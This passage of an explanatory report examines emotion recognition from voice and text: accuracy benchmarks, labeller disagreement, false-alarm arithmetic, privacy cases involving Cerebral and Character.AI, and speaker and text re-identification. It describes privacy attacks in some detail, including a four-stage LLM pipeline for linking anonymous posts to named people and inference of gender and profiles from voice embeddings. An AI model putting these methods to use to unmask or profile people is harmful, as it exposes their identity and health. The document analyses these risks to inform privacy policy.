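Cerebral's detector used a list of crisis phrases to keep about 90% of messages away from its statistical model, a simple and effective form of data minimization. But every alert contained the message text and a link to the patient's medical record, because a specialist had to know whom to contact. Privacy methods therefore suit a chatbot that adjusts its tone, or a researcher who wants averages, much better than a service that must identify people to send them help.

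Even where identity is unnecessary, the engineering argument holds only if the protected signal still carries the speaker's emotion and nobody can recover their identity or health from it. That is not a safe assumption, because the same parts of the body shape how emotion, identity and health affect a voice.

### Regulating use and leaving inference alone

If the same inference can be used to call a counsellor or to time a sales offer, a regulator could restrict its use in sales and still allow the inference. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, makes a similar argument against a European ban. Critics cite China's use of emotion recognition against Uyghurs, and the Center replies that the United States and the EU have civil liberties protections that China lacks. On this view, the danger comes from how an institution may use an inference about someone's emotions.

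This approach avoids the difficulty of defining a ban for language models, because a regulator can forbid an advertising department from using an inference without banning the inference itself. Some proposals also focus on disclosure. *Feeling Machines* (2025) recommends that regulators require clear and persistent notices that an emotionally responsive system is an AI. Such a notice would do little for Ruth, who already knows she is typing to a machine but may not know that it is estimating her mood.

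The standard reply is that data collected for care doesn't stay with the people who provide care. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that Cerebral, the company that had cut the wait for help to minutes, had promised confidentiality but passed sensitive information about nearly 3.2 million people to third parties, including advertising platforms such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok, through tracking tools on its website and apps. The complaint also alleged that Cerebral had mailed postcards without envelopes to over 6,000 patients, with wording that appeared to reveal their diagnoses, and had failed to block former employees from patients' records. It did not concern the crisis detector's labels.

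Defenders of use rules can answer that the law worked, since Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million and accepted a permanent ban on using health information for most advertising. But the order came after the disclosures, and no order can undo what third parties have already learned.

Bankruptcy is a harder problem, because another company can take over from the one that made the promises. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, put its platform up for auction in 2026. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the assets included risk scores for users Character.AI had flagged and chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including conversations about self-harm with "therapist" characters. Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions objected that the proposed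 terms would not bind the buyer to the existing privacy policy and would let it resell the data.

The company rejects that description. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says the winning bidder will run the platform, user information will transfer so people can keep their accounts, and data from users under 18 will not transfer. It describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but mentions no contractual limit on resale. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

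These cases are strong evidence against relying only on rules that govern use, but they don't justify a ban on inference. If Character.AI had never calculated a risk score, the buyer would still receive the conversations and could calculate one itself. Deleting the conversations would have helped. The FTC took a similar approach when it ordered Cerebral to set a retention schedule and delete most data not needed for treatment, payment or healthcare operations unless the consumer agrees to its retention.

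The most defensible version of the permissive view lets a chatbot infer distress, respond to it and then discard the inference. But OpenAI's safety summaries work because they carry a warning from one conversation to the next, and a system that had discarded its inference from Thursday would misread Ruth's question on Saturday. OpenAI limits the summaries to safety and keeps them only "for a limited time", but it has not said how long, and it can change the policy.

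### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, and a person who shares Prégent's view of expressive discretion may oppose even a perfectly secure system. Much of the rest turns on questions that evidence can answer:

1. How accurately can software infer emotion from speech and text? EPIC considers it unreliable, but Cerebral's detector did well at a narrow task.
2. Can someone identify a person from a voice or a conversation after the names are gone?
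3. Do emotional conversations influence which advertisements people see, despite the exclusions that companies announce?
4. Does knowing a person's mood make advertising more effective? If the gain is tiny, companies have less reason to exploit sadness, and less to lose from a rule against it.
5. Can technical protections hide identity and preserve emotion when a determined attacker tries to undo them?
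6. Do limits on use and retention survive a change of owner or a shortage of money?
7. Does earlier detection of distress or illness improve people's health, or does it only produce faster alerts?

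## How accurately emotion can be inferred from speech and text

Published scores for speech emotion recognition range from below 30% to above 90%. Most of the variation comes from differences between tests, especially in who is speaking and who decides which emotion label is correct. The system that outputs "sadness, 0.63" for Ruth's voice could score well on recordings of actors and still be wrong about most ordinary speakers.

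### How researchers score a system

Plain accuracy, the share of clips a system labels correctly, is misleading when one emotion is much more common than the others. If 90 of 100 clips are neutral and 10 are sad, a system that labels every clip neutral is 90% accurate but never detects sadness.

Researchers therefore often report unweighted average recall (UAR). Recall for an emotion is the share of its clips that the system labels correctly, and UAR is the plain average of recall over all K emotions:

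UAR = (1/K) Σ_k (clips of emotion k that the system labels k / all clips of emotion k)

The always-neutral system has a recall of 100% for neutral and 0% for sadness, so its UAR is 50%, the same as random guessing between the two. With eight emotions, guessing gives 12.5%. Some papers, such as *Towards Fine-Grained and Multi-Granular Contrastive Language-Speech Pre-training* (2026), call this measure unweighted accuracy.

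Another common measure, macro-F1, also accounts for precision, which for sadness is the share of a system's "sad" labels that are right. The F1 score for each emotion is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and macro-F1 is the average of these scores.

### Actors and strangers

Many of the highest scores come from tests on recordings of actors reading fixed sentences in an assigned emotion. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained seven published systems twice on each of three collections of such recordings. They first split the clips at random, as is common, so the same actors appeared in both the training and test sets. When they then kept the test actors out of training, accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points.

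In the worst case, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 25.0%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. A system trained on recordings of a particular actor performing anger can match a new clip to the old ones, but that doesn't help with Ruth, whose voice wasn't in the training data. Some of the original developers had also made altered copies of each clip before splitting the data, so near-duplicates ended up in both the training and test sets.

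The largest drops probably overstate the problem, because they occurred on a collection with four speakers, where a system tested on one speaker could learn from only three. The best system, built on a network first trained on unlabelled speech, fell only from 96.8% to 89.9% on a German collection, so software can recognize acted emotion in a stranger's voice.

Speech emotion recognition is less accurate when the style of acting changes. The model in *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) scored 76.4% on the collection it was trained on and 46.6% on another with more theatrical performances. Its predictions on the second set clustered by arousal, so it could still distinguish agitated voices from calm ones but often chose the wrong emotion. *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports an unweighted average recall (UAR) of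 74.2% on the same theatrical recordings for a model with no training on them. That was the best result from many settings, and the score varied considerably with how many times the researchers repeated the audio and the prompt.

### Ordinary speech

People in podcasts speak their own words and are not asked to convey a particular emotion. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* used podcast clips from speakers the systems had not heard before, and 93 research teams took part. The winning system, described in *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), labelled 43.2% of the test clips correctly, about three and a half times the 12.5% expected from guessing. *MATER* (2025), another paper from the challenge, reports that the 3,200 test clips were spread evenly over eight emotions, so this accuracy is also the unweighted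 average recall (UAR).

The winning system combined 14 models, most of which used both audio and a transcript. The organizers, Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), also identify combining audio and text as effective. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a dozen systems on 3,113 clips from a newer version of the same podcast collection, and the best macro-F1 was still only 0.402. These scores are for unaltered voices, and anonymization can lower them.

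### Models that take in audio directly

Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested six open language models that take in sound directly, like the one behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, without training them on emotion. The models had 4.7 to 8.9 billion parameters, and their macro-F1 ranged from 0.160 to 0.311. For all six, the probabilities attached to their answers were further from the listeners' votes than a constant answer based on how common each emotion was in the collection. If such a model had produced Ruth's 0.63, there would be very little reason to trust the number.

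Much of the models' performance came from the words. The best of the six kept 84% of its score when given only a transcript. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, identified the emotion from the audio 34.9% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. For laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, it was correct 15.7% of the time.

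More recent commercial models have not closed the gap. In *VocalAffectBench* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 44.3% of 280 clips and OpenAI's realtime model on 27.9%. The six systems tested labelled clips neutral far too often and recognized only 15.0% of the fearful ones, a poor result for detecting distress by tone. A model's stated confidence is also little help in judging whether its label is right. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes a test on acted German speech in which Gemini's own labels matched the intended emotion 30.1% of the time, at an average stated confidence of 0.82. It attributes part of the mismatch to Gemini's freedom to choose any word, since the actors had worked from a short list.

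*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that models did better when they had a reference recording for comparison than when they had to name an emotion from a single clip. A kitchen assistant that has heard Ruth every day for years could have this advantage, because it could compare her voice on Thursday with her usual one. But the advantage is not reliable. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), Gemini 3.8 scored only 50% at identifying which of two clips sounded frustrated, because it chose the second clip 94% of the time, whichever one was frustrated.

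Low scores also don't prove that the information is missing. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) had Gemini 3.7 Flash write a note on how callers sounded before it acted on their calls. In its notes on 30 emotional calls, the model understated, denied or mislabelled the caller's state, for example by describing a sobbing caller as "stressed and weary". Yet it had identified the cue in 22 of those calls when choosing from a list. Today's error rate is therefore weak protection for a recording that a company keeps.

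### When the labellers disagree

Studies of natural speech usually treat the emotion that most listeners chose as the correct answer. At least five people labelled each clip in the podcast collection, and they often disagreed. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) measures this disagreement with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes are spread evenly over all the labels. Five votes split two, one, one and one among nine possible labels score about 0.61. Between 20% and 34% of the clips, depending on the part of the collection, scored above 0.6.

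This limits what a score means in two ways. First, if three of five listeners hear sadness in a clip and two hear nothing in particular, a system that answers "neutral" is marked wrong, even though two listeners agree with it. A score of 100% would mean that the system always matched the majority, which no individual listener does. Second, the challenge left clips without an agreed label out of its test, as *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) explains. A deployed product can't exclude such clips, and Ruth's request about the restaurant may be one of them.

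Listeners disagree about which emotion they hear even when the speakers are actors. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), labellers who heard Thai actors reached an agreement of 0.413, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, well below the usual threshold of 0.667. The paper advises researchers to drop the clips with low agreement, which makes the data more consistent but the resulting test easier than real life.

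Some developers have started to treat disagreement among listeners as information. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained their system on the full spread of listeners' votes, which let them use about 20,000 clips that had no consensus label. When they used single labels instead, performance fell by an average of 8% in the component models they tested. A system of this type predicts what emotion a group of listeners would hear in Ruth's voice, which may not be what she feels.

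### What writers say they felt

Researchers can check emotions inferred from text by asking the writer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who marked which of 28 labels applied to their posts. Human labellers and five language models from 2024 then tried to reproduce the writers' answers.

The models reached a macro-F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for people who shared the post author's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for people who differed on at least two of these. The models were mediocre but still did better overall than human strangers. Labellers similar to the author did as well as the models or better on grief and sadness. Nearly everyone succeeded when a post contained words like "happy" or "thank you", but struggled with posts such as one introducing a pet dove, which its author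 had labelled with love, excitement and optimism.

The writers had marked the emotions they thought their posts expressed, sometimes months later, which is not quite the same as recording what they felt. A 2026 competition came closer to that by having US service workers answer the question "How are you feeling?" and rate their own mood at the time, with valence from 0 to 4 and arousal from 0 to 2. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, gave GPT-5 some rated examples and had it estimate the other ratings. Its estimates correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The average error for valence was about 0.6 points on the five-point scale.

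That is accurate enough to tell bad days from good ones much of the time. The question invited people to talk about their feelings, and almost half the training entries were lists of feeling words, but valence estimates were no worse on the essays alone. The arousal result depended largely on people whose earlier entries GPT-5 could learn from. A chatbot with a long memory has a similar advantage, though its users don't normally supply ratings.

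The same team also tried to predict how a person's mood would change by the next entry. The best models used the person's earlier ratings without the text, which added little. This strengthens the privacy concern about stored labels. If a company deletes Ruth's messages but keeps a series of mood scores, it may have kept the data that best predicts how her mood will change. Scores inferred by a system would presumably predict less well than the self-ratings in the study.

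### Whether expression reveals feeling

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues made the main scientific objection in the 2019 review of facial research that EPIC relies on. An observer can reliably infer anger from a scowl only if angry people scowl fairly consistently, other people rarely scowl, and both patterns hold across cultures and situations. They argued that the evidence meets none of these conditions well enough. People express the same emotion in different ways and make the same face for different reasons. The argument also applies to the voice, because Ruth would sound much the same if she were exhausted.

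El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested the objection on speech and found that it holds for arousal. They trained models on podcast clips with listeners' labels and then applied them to 273 unscripted monologues. The speakers had rated their own feelings straight after talking. To compare the two, the researchers used the concordance correlation coefficient:

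CCC = 2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

The agreement score equals 1 only if the predictions match the ratings exactly, and it falls if they are consistently too high or too low. For arousal, the voice model scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings and 0.03 against speakers' own reports. Human listeners did no better at matching the speakers' reports, so the software is not the only reason for the low score.

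For valence, most models reached around 0.3, but the results varied sharply with how much a monologue's content seemed to matter to the speaker personally. A language model working from the transcript reached 0.8 on the most significant monologues, while the models were near zero on the least significant ones. This is the most interesting reply to Barrett and colleagues because it suggests that expression and feeling are loosely linked in general but fairly tightly linked when people talk about something important to them. The finding needs confirmation, because the language model that made the best predictions also rated the monologues' significance and may have rated as significant the passages it could predict easily.

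If the pattern is real, emotion inference is most accurate on what people most want to keep private. A system would learn almost nothing from Ruth's voice as she cancels a restaurant booking, but a good deal from a typed message such as "I keep laying two places at dinner." EPIC's objection that emotion inference is inaccurate would then be strong for tone of voice but weak for typed confidences.

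Another reply to Barrett is to claim only that a model estimates which emotion listeners would perceive, as the model by Bellver-Soler and colleagues does. Barrett's argument does not rule out such estimates, and they may be all a call centre needs. The objection applies again once someone records the output in a profile as a fact about the customer.

### Languages, accents and groups

Performance differs across languages, but the size of the gap is hard to state because the tests also differ. On Persian speech, systems in *PARSA-Bench* (2026) had F1 scores from 0.18 to 0.56. The system by Bellver-Soler and colleagues averaged 0.433 on 21 unseen collections in 13 languages. Bellver-Soler and colleagues report no results by accent, so the average could hide poor results for accents such as Glaswegian or Nigerian English.

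For text, the clearest evidence of group differences comes from Okawa and colleagues' work on emotion trees. They asked Llama 405B to name the emotion in written scenarios from the viewpoint of different people, with openings such as "As a woman, I think". The answers varied systematically with the viewpoint. The model often mislabelled negative emotions as shame when answering as an Asian person and as guilt when answering as a Hindu. When answering as a physically disabled person, it mislabelled 26.5% of all the emotions as frustration. Errors compounded when identities were combined, and overall accuracy was lowest for the viewpoint of a low-income Black woman.

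Okawa and colleagues then gave 135 scenarios to 60 people, who made some of the same errors as the model. Black participants and the model in a Black persona both tended to mistake fear for anger, while women and the model in a female persona tended to mistake anger for fear. The human biases were stronger than the model's, but only 16 participants were Black.

These experiments tested simulated readers of invented scenes, not how well a chatbot recognizes a disabled user's feelings. But a chatbot with a memory may have stored that a user is disabled, and if it makes the same association, it could record "frustration" where it would record "sadness" for another user who said the same thing. A related problem appeared in the study by Li and colleagues, where human labellers understood people like themselves better. Giving the language models an author's age, gender and race improved their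 results only marginally.

### What a flag is worth

False alarms can outnumber real cases even when distress is far more common than the suicidal messages that OpenAI looks for. Imagine a service with 1,000 users, of whom 5% are in severe distress. Its detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 40 of the 50 people in distress and 95 of the other 950, so the chance that a flagged person is in distress is

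(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.040 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

If the detector flags Ruth and nothing else is known about her, there is about a 70% chance that it is wrong. The flag is enough reason for a chatbot to ask how she is, but not for anyone to alert her family. The same calculation applies to software that looks for depression in a person's voice.

An advertiser can benefit from the flag without knowing whether Ruth herself is in distress. People in severe distress make up 5% of all users but 30% of flagged users, an almost sixfold increase. As a hypothetical example, an offer might sell to 2% of people in distress and 1% of others. If the advertiser showed it to everyone, 1.05% would buy. If the advertiser showed it only to flagged users, about 1.3% would buy, which is nearly a quarter more sales per advertisement.

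A detector that is too inaccurate for judging an individual can therefore still be accurate enough for exploiting a group. EPIC argues that emotion recognition both fails and does harm, and this partly explains how both claims can be true. It also means companies can't defend emotional targeting by pointing out how often the labels are wrong.

Repeated readings can make a profile more accurate than a single flag, but less so when the detector makes the same mistake in each conversation. If its mistakes were independent, a user flagged in both of two conversations would have about a 77% chance of being in distress. In practice they are not independent. Someone who always speaks in a flat voice will set off the same detector again and again, which will raise the profile's estimate of distress without making it more accurate.

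### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful study would ask people who already use a conversational agent, at random moments, how they feel. Researchers would compare those answers with what software infers from voice, words and conversation history, both for new users and for users on whom it has extensive data. They would include ambiguous cases and publish results by language, accent and demographic group. They would also report what share of distress flags are correct when distress is as common as it is in real use.

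If such a study found that software could match people's own reports of their emotions in personal conversations at around 0.7 or 0.8, EPIC would have to give up its claim that detecting emotion is close to impossible, at least for text, but its privacy argument would become stronger. A result near 0.3 would support Barrett and colleagues and make it hard to justify any decision about an individual based on an emotion label.

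Self-reports can also be wrong, because people misjudge their feelings or answer carelessly, and Li and colleagues suspected that some of the writers in their study had done so. For severe distress, researchers could add a clinician's assessment. Measuring the effect on advertising requires a separate experiment that compares sales from advertisements with and without the emotional signal, since even a detector that is usually wrong about individuals might raise sales.

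## Whether people can be identified from their voice and their conversations

The company behind Ruth's chatbot rarely has to work out who she is, because her account already holds her email address. Identification becomes an issue when her recordings or messages reach someone who is not supposed to know her name. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) lists researchers, public datasets, courts and advertising as destinations for chatbot logs, usually after someone has removed names and places. Some recipients don't have to work out who she is either, because trackers can attach an email address to a chat.

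A recipient without that shortcut could compare Ruth's voice with recordings of known speakers, infer traits such as her age, or link her anonymous messages to a named person. These attacks need different data and fail in different ways, so a good result for one is little evidence that the others would work.

### Matching a voice to a known speaker

A speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. It starts with enrolment, in which a neural network turns a recording of a known speaker into an embedding. Developers have trained this network to give similar embeddings to recordings of the same person and different ones to recordings of different people. When a new recording arrives, the network produces a second embedding, and the system measures how closely the two agree. A common measure for embeddings a and b is

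s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If s reaches a threshold t, the system declares a match.

The equal error rate (EER) balances two errors:

false match rate = share of different-speaker pairs with s ≥ t

false non-match rate = share of same-speaker pairs with s < t

Suppose testers compare 1,000 pairs of samples from the same person and 1,000 pairs from different people. At a threshold of 0.4, the system wrongly accepts 50 of the different-person pairs and wrongly rejects 10 of the same-person pairs. At 0.6, it wrongly accepts 10 and wrongly rejects 50. At 0.5, it makes 20 errors of each kind, so the equal error rate (EER) is 2%.

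The EER is convenient for comparing systems, but an attacker doesn't have to use the threshold where the two error rates are equal. A stalker who wants fewer false matches would set it higher and accept more misses. The EER also describes one comparison at a time, which suits a kitchen assistant checking whether the speaker is Ruth. Someone with an unlabelled recording and a database of named voices has to search the whole database. In this task, which *VoxBlink2* (2024) calls open-set identification, the system has to find the right person among the enrolled speakers or recognize that the speaker isn't one of them. Researchers have studied this much less than one-to-one verification, partly because they lacked large tests.

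### Why the size of the candidate pool matters

If a system wrongly matches 1% of different-speaker pairs and someone searches for a speaker among N candidates, the expected number of false matches is (N − 1) × 0.01. With 10,000 candidates, that is about 100. The table assumes that the true speaker is among the candidates and always matches.

| Candidates | Expected false matches | Share of all matches that are correct, over many searches |
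|---|---|---|
| 4 (a household) | 0.03 | 97% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The same system is therefore excellent at telling apart the few people in a kitchen and close to useless for picking a stranger out of a city. An attacker can do better than the figures in the table by taking only the highest score, but a larger pool is more likely to contain someone who sounds very much like Ruth. A shortlist can also be enough for an attacker willing to check names by hand. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested disguised voices partly by counting how often the true speaker appeared among the top 50 candidates.

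*Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) likewise notes that false alarms are hardest to control in large galleries. In its tests with galleries of 75 people, the rate at which a baseline system detected and correctly named enrolled speakers ranged from 76.2% to 91.5%, depending on which 75 the researchers had drawn. An average error rate can therefore obscure how much easier or harder some people's voices are to identify. Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024) also examined the number of comparisons an attacker must make, along with the type of recording, in their study of patients' speech, *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*.

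Other information can quickly shrink the pool of possible speakers. Suppose Ruth lives in a town of 50,000 people and a transcript shows that she was widowed in the past three weeks. If 1% of the town dies each year, about 29 people died in that period, and perhaps ten of them left a widow. A voice search across the town would produce about 500 false matches, while a search among those ten women would produce 0.09 on average. The attacker would still need recordings of the ten women, which is an obstacle if none of them has posted a video. An error rate for voice matching therefore can't show on its own whether a recording is safe to share, because much depends on what the speaker said in it.

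An attacker may not need a specialized speaker system either. *The Model Hears You* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI that accepts audio, identified speakers in clips it had not been given before, without relying on what they said. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tested four types of embedding designed for general sound tasks. With all four, an attacker choosing among five speakers was right more often than the 20% expected from guessing. A company therefore can't assume it has removed Ruth's identity by deleting the audio and keeping the embedding, although a test with only five speakers doesn't show that such embeddings could identify her in a large group.

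### What an emotion model gives away

In *Privacy Risks in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Alsenani, Guha and Vinciarelli (2023) of the University of Glasgow tested a design that might seem to protect the speaker. A device runs the first part of an emotion model and sends only the resulting numbers to the cloud, which runs the rest. The researchers asked whether someone who intercepted those numbers could tell the speaker's gender. The emotion model classified speech as angry, happy, sad or neutral with a modest 63% accuracy.

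The attacker was a second neural network trained to tell men's voices from women's. It was right 95% of the time when it had the same design and training recordings as the emotion model, compared with 49% for guessing. With the same design but different training recordings, it was still right 82% or 83% of the time. Networks with other designs generally did much worse, and the lowest score was 51%. Training the attacker to recognize emotion as well as gender made little difference.

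The low figures may understate the risk, because Alsenani and colleagues trained the attackers on ordinary speech data rather than on intercepted numbers. A score of 51% may mean only that a network couldn't use the numbers in that form. An attacker who collected some intercepted data and trained on it would probably do better. The finding that later layers of the emotion model leaked less than early ones is more useful to engineers, because it means a device can reduce the leak by doing more of the processing itself.

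The attacker identified gender more often from sad and neutral speech than from angry speech. In the tests with the same network design but different training recordings, it was correct for 88% to 89% of sad clips but only 66% to 69% of angry ones. Alsenani and colleagues suggest that low-arousal speech may be riskier in general, which would make Ruth's flat request a risky one to send. However, the collection contained only ten speakers, so the difference could easily be specific to them.

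Knowing a speaker's gender also does little to identify them. Singling out one person among 10,000 takes log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 yes-or-no answers, and gender supplies at most one. The Glasgow study demonstrates attribute inference but didn't test whether an emotion model reveals who is speaking.

### Other traits in a voice

Users can directly ask language models that accept audio about a speaker. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on such questions, using more than 22,000 clips of real people for whom the researchers had factual records. Nine of the models, which the researchers class as open source, averaged 92.9% on gender but far less on health (42.9%), age (30.5%) and income (25.9%). However, one of the nine, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, reached 61.2% on income and 58.3% on education.

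The models did worse than guessing when given only transcripts, so they were evidently using the sound. It is less clear that they were using the voice itself, because most of the clips came from public lectures, and a model might associate a good microphone or a large hall with a well-paid speaker. These results are therefore poor evidence that a model could infer Ruth's income from four seconds of audio recorded in her kitchen.

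Some commercial models refused to answer certain questions. GPT-4o's audio version refused every question about weight and 94% of those about income. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61% of the income questions but fewer than 2% of those about gender. These refusals protect Ruth only from people who use those products. Anyone who has her recording can run an open model, and the open models in the test almost never refused to state a speaker's gender.

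Newer models are better at some of this but still not as good as people. In *VoxSafeBench*, Gemini 3 Pro chose the correct age group out of three 76% of the time, compared with 95% for human listeners. It distinguished native from non-native accents 90% of the time, compared with 98.5% for people.

Traits pose a greater privacy risk in combination. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) inferred gender, age group, accent and profession from recordings of 72 celebrities. Two genders, three age groups, 29 accents and six professions give 1,044 possible profiles. Based on their true rather than inferred traits, 38.9% of the celebrities had a profile that no one else in the group shared.

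The researchers then simulated an attack. They inferred a profile from one short recording of an unnamed speaker and looked for the same profile among those inferred from many recordings of named speakers. If several people matched, they picked one at random. They identified the right person about 33% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing.

The inferences were often wrong. From a single recording, the software got profession right 53% of the time and accent 64%. These mistakes sometimes hid people, but the attack worked slightly better with inferred profiles of the named speakers than with their true ones. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors. If software wrongly labels Ruth a 40-year-old teacher every time she speaks, that label can still link her recordings.

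The equal error rate (EER) doesn't measure this kind of risk, because the standard tests compare one voice signal with another and don't use profiles. When the attack compared inferred profiles, it identified between 18% and 29% of speakers even from anonymized recordings. However, the pool contained only 72 people. Among 10,000 people, most profiles would fit several candidates, and the people at risk would be those with rare combinations of traits, such as an unusual accent for their profession.

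### Linking a nameless text to a named person

Linking text to a person used to require structured data or a patient investigator. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, which was possible because both were lists of titles, scores and dates. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) showed that language models can do similar matching with ordinary prose.

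The method has four stages. First, a language model extracts details that might help identify the writer, such as a profession, a region or an unusual hobby, and summarises them. Software then turns the summary into an embedding and searches for the candidates with the most similar summaries. Next, a language model compares the best candidates in more depth and chooses one or none. Finally, the method ranks its answers by confidence, so an attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

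In one test, the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and other direct identifiers from the accounts. At 90% precision, recall (the share of findable people whom the method linked correctly) was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with about 89,000. An adaptation of the Netflix attack had 0.1% recall on the full pool. The method works much better on large pools than the voice matcher in the table above, because several specific facts together can rule out nearly everyone.

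People are much easier to identify when they have written more. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into two periods at least a year apart and tried to match the halves. Recall was 67.3% at 90% precision, but it was 8.5% when they used only people's opinions about films. With film opinions, recall ranged from 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

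These figures probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to stay anonymous. The researchers needed to confirm people's identities, so they used Hacker News users who had publicly linked their own LinkedIn pages. Such people may reveal more than others. Two halves of one Reddit account are also more alike than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real attacks even if recall doesn't.

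Most of their tests also assume that every unnamed person is somewhere in the candidate pool. If only a fraction π of them are, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

where TPR is the recall, FMR is the share of findable people for whom the method names someone else, and FPIR is the share of people absent from the pool for whom it names anyone at all. Take a method with a TPR of 0.60, an FMR of 0.05 and an FPIR of 0.02. If everyone is in the pool, 92% of its answers are right. If only one person in a hundred is, the figure drops to 23%.

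An attacker can respond by keeping only the highest-confidence answers. The researchers estimate that a version of their method would still find about 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one in 10,000 people had one, though they note that such estimates are unstable. Most people would be safe, but the badly exposed minority matters most when a company is deciding whether to publish a million conversations.

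### The Anthropic interviews

In one test, Lermen and colleagues tried to identify scientists from their conversations with an AI interviewer. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts in which 125 scientists described how they used AI in their work. The researchers gave a language model with web access summaries of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The model gave names for 11 of them, of which the researchers judged nine correct and two wrong. It declined or gave no answer for the other 22. In an earlier attempt, the researcher Tianshi Li had identified 6 of 24.

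Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check these answers, because the true names aren't public. Still, outsiders put names to some transcripts of interviews conducted by an AI, even after the company had removed what it considered identifying. Scientists are easy to identify, though, because they publish papers about the projects they described in the interviews. Most people who confide in a chatbot have no such public record. Ruth's messages about the dinner table match no publication, and her husband's death is probably the only thing in them that a stranger could look up.

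### What redaction leaves behind

Zaman and Garimella examined what remains in chatbot histories after people's descriptions of themselves are removed. They paid users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and asked them their age, gender and country. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. Work and education accounted for a quarter of these, daily habits for 18.7%, and mental state, personality or mood for 11.6%. Users rarely stated their age or gender explicitly. The median user revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history, and disclosures then continued at a fairly steady rate.

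For the inference test, Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, removed every message in which it found a direct statement about the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. It then read the remaining messages of 1,057 users and guessed which groups each user belonged to. The scores are F1 scores averaged over the groups in proportion to their size. The comparison column shows a simpler statistical model's scores.

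| Trait | Llama 3.3 | Simpler model | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

When the model eventually settled on a user's correct country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of their history to do so, compared with 70% for age.

The country score is the least surprising of the three. Brazilians often write in Portuguese, which makes their country easy to guess, and the filter didn't specifically look for statements about where someone lives. References to local slang or currency also seem to have helped. The gender result is better evidence that redaction fails, since the filter was designed to remove direct statements of gender. For age, the language model barely beat the simpler one.

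The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella found four recurring assumptions in its written explanations: technical topics suggest a man, technical skill suggests a Western country, fluent English suggests an American, and contemporary interests suggest someone young. The model identified only half of the women as women. It misjudged the country of about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

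Even after redaction, therefore, people who fit the model's assumptions lose their privacy, while others acquire a false profile that they can't see or correct. Ruth, who is 61, belongs to the age group that the model never recognized, so a company that acts on her profile would treat her as someone else. The errors may not protect her privacy either, because consistent errors can still help to link a person's records, as the voice study by Rahman and colleagues showed.

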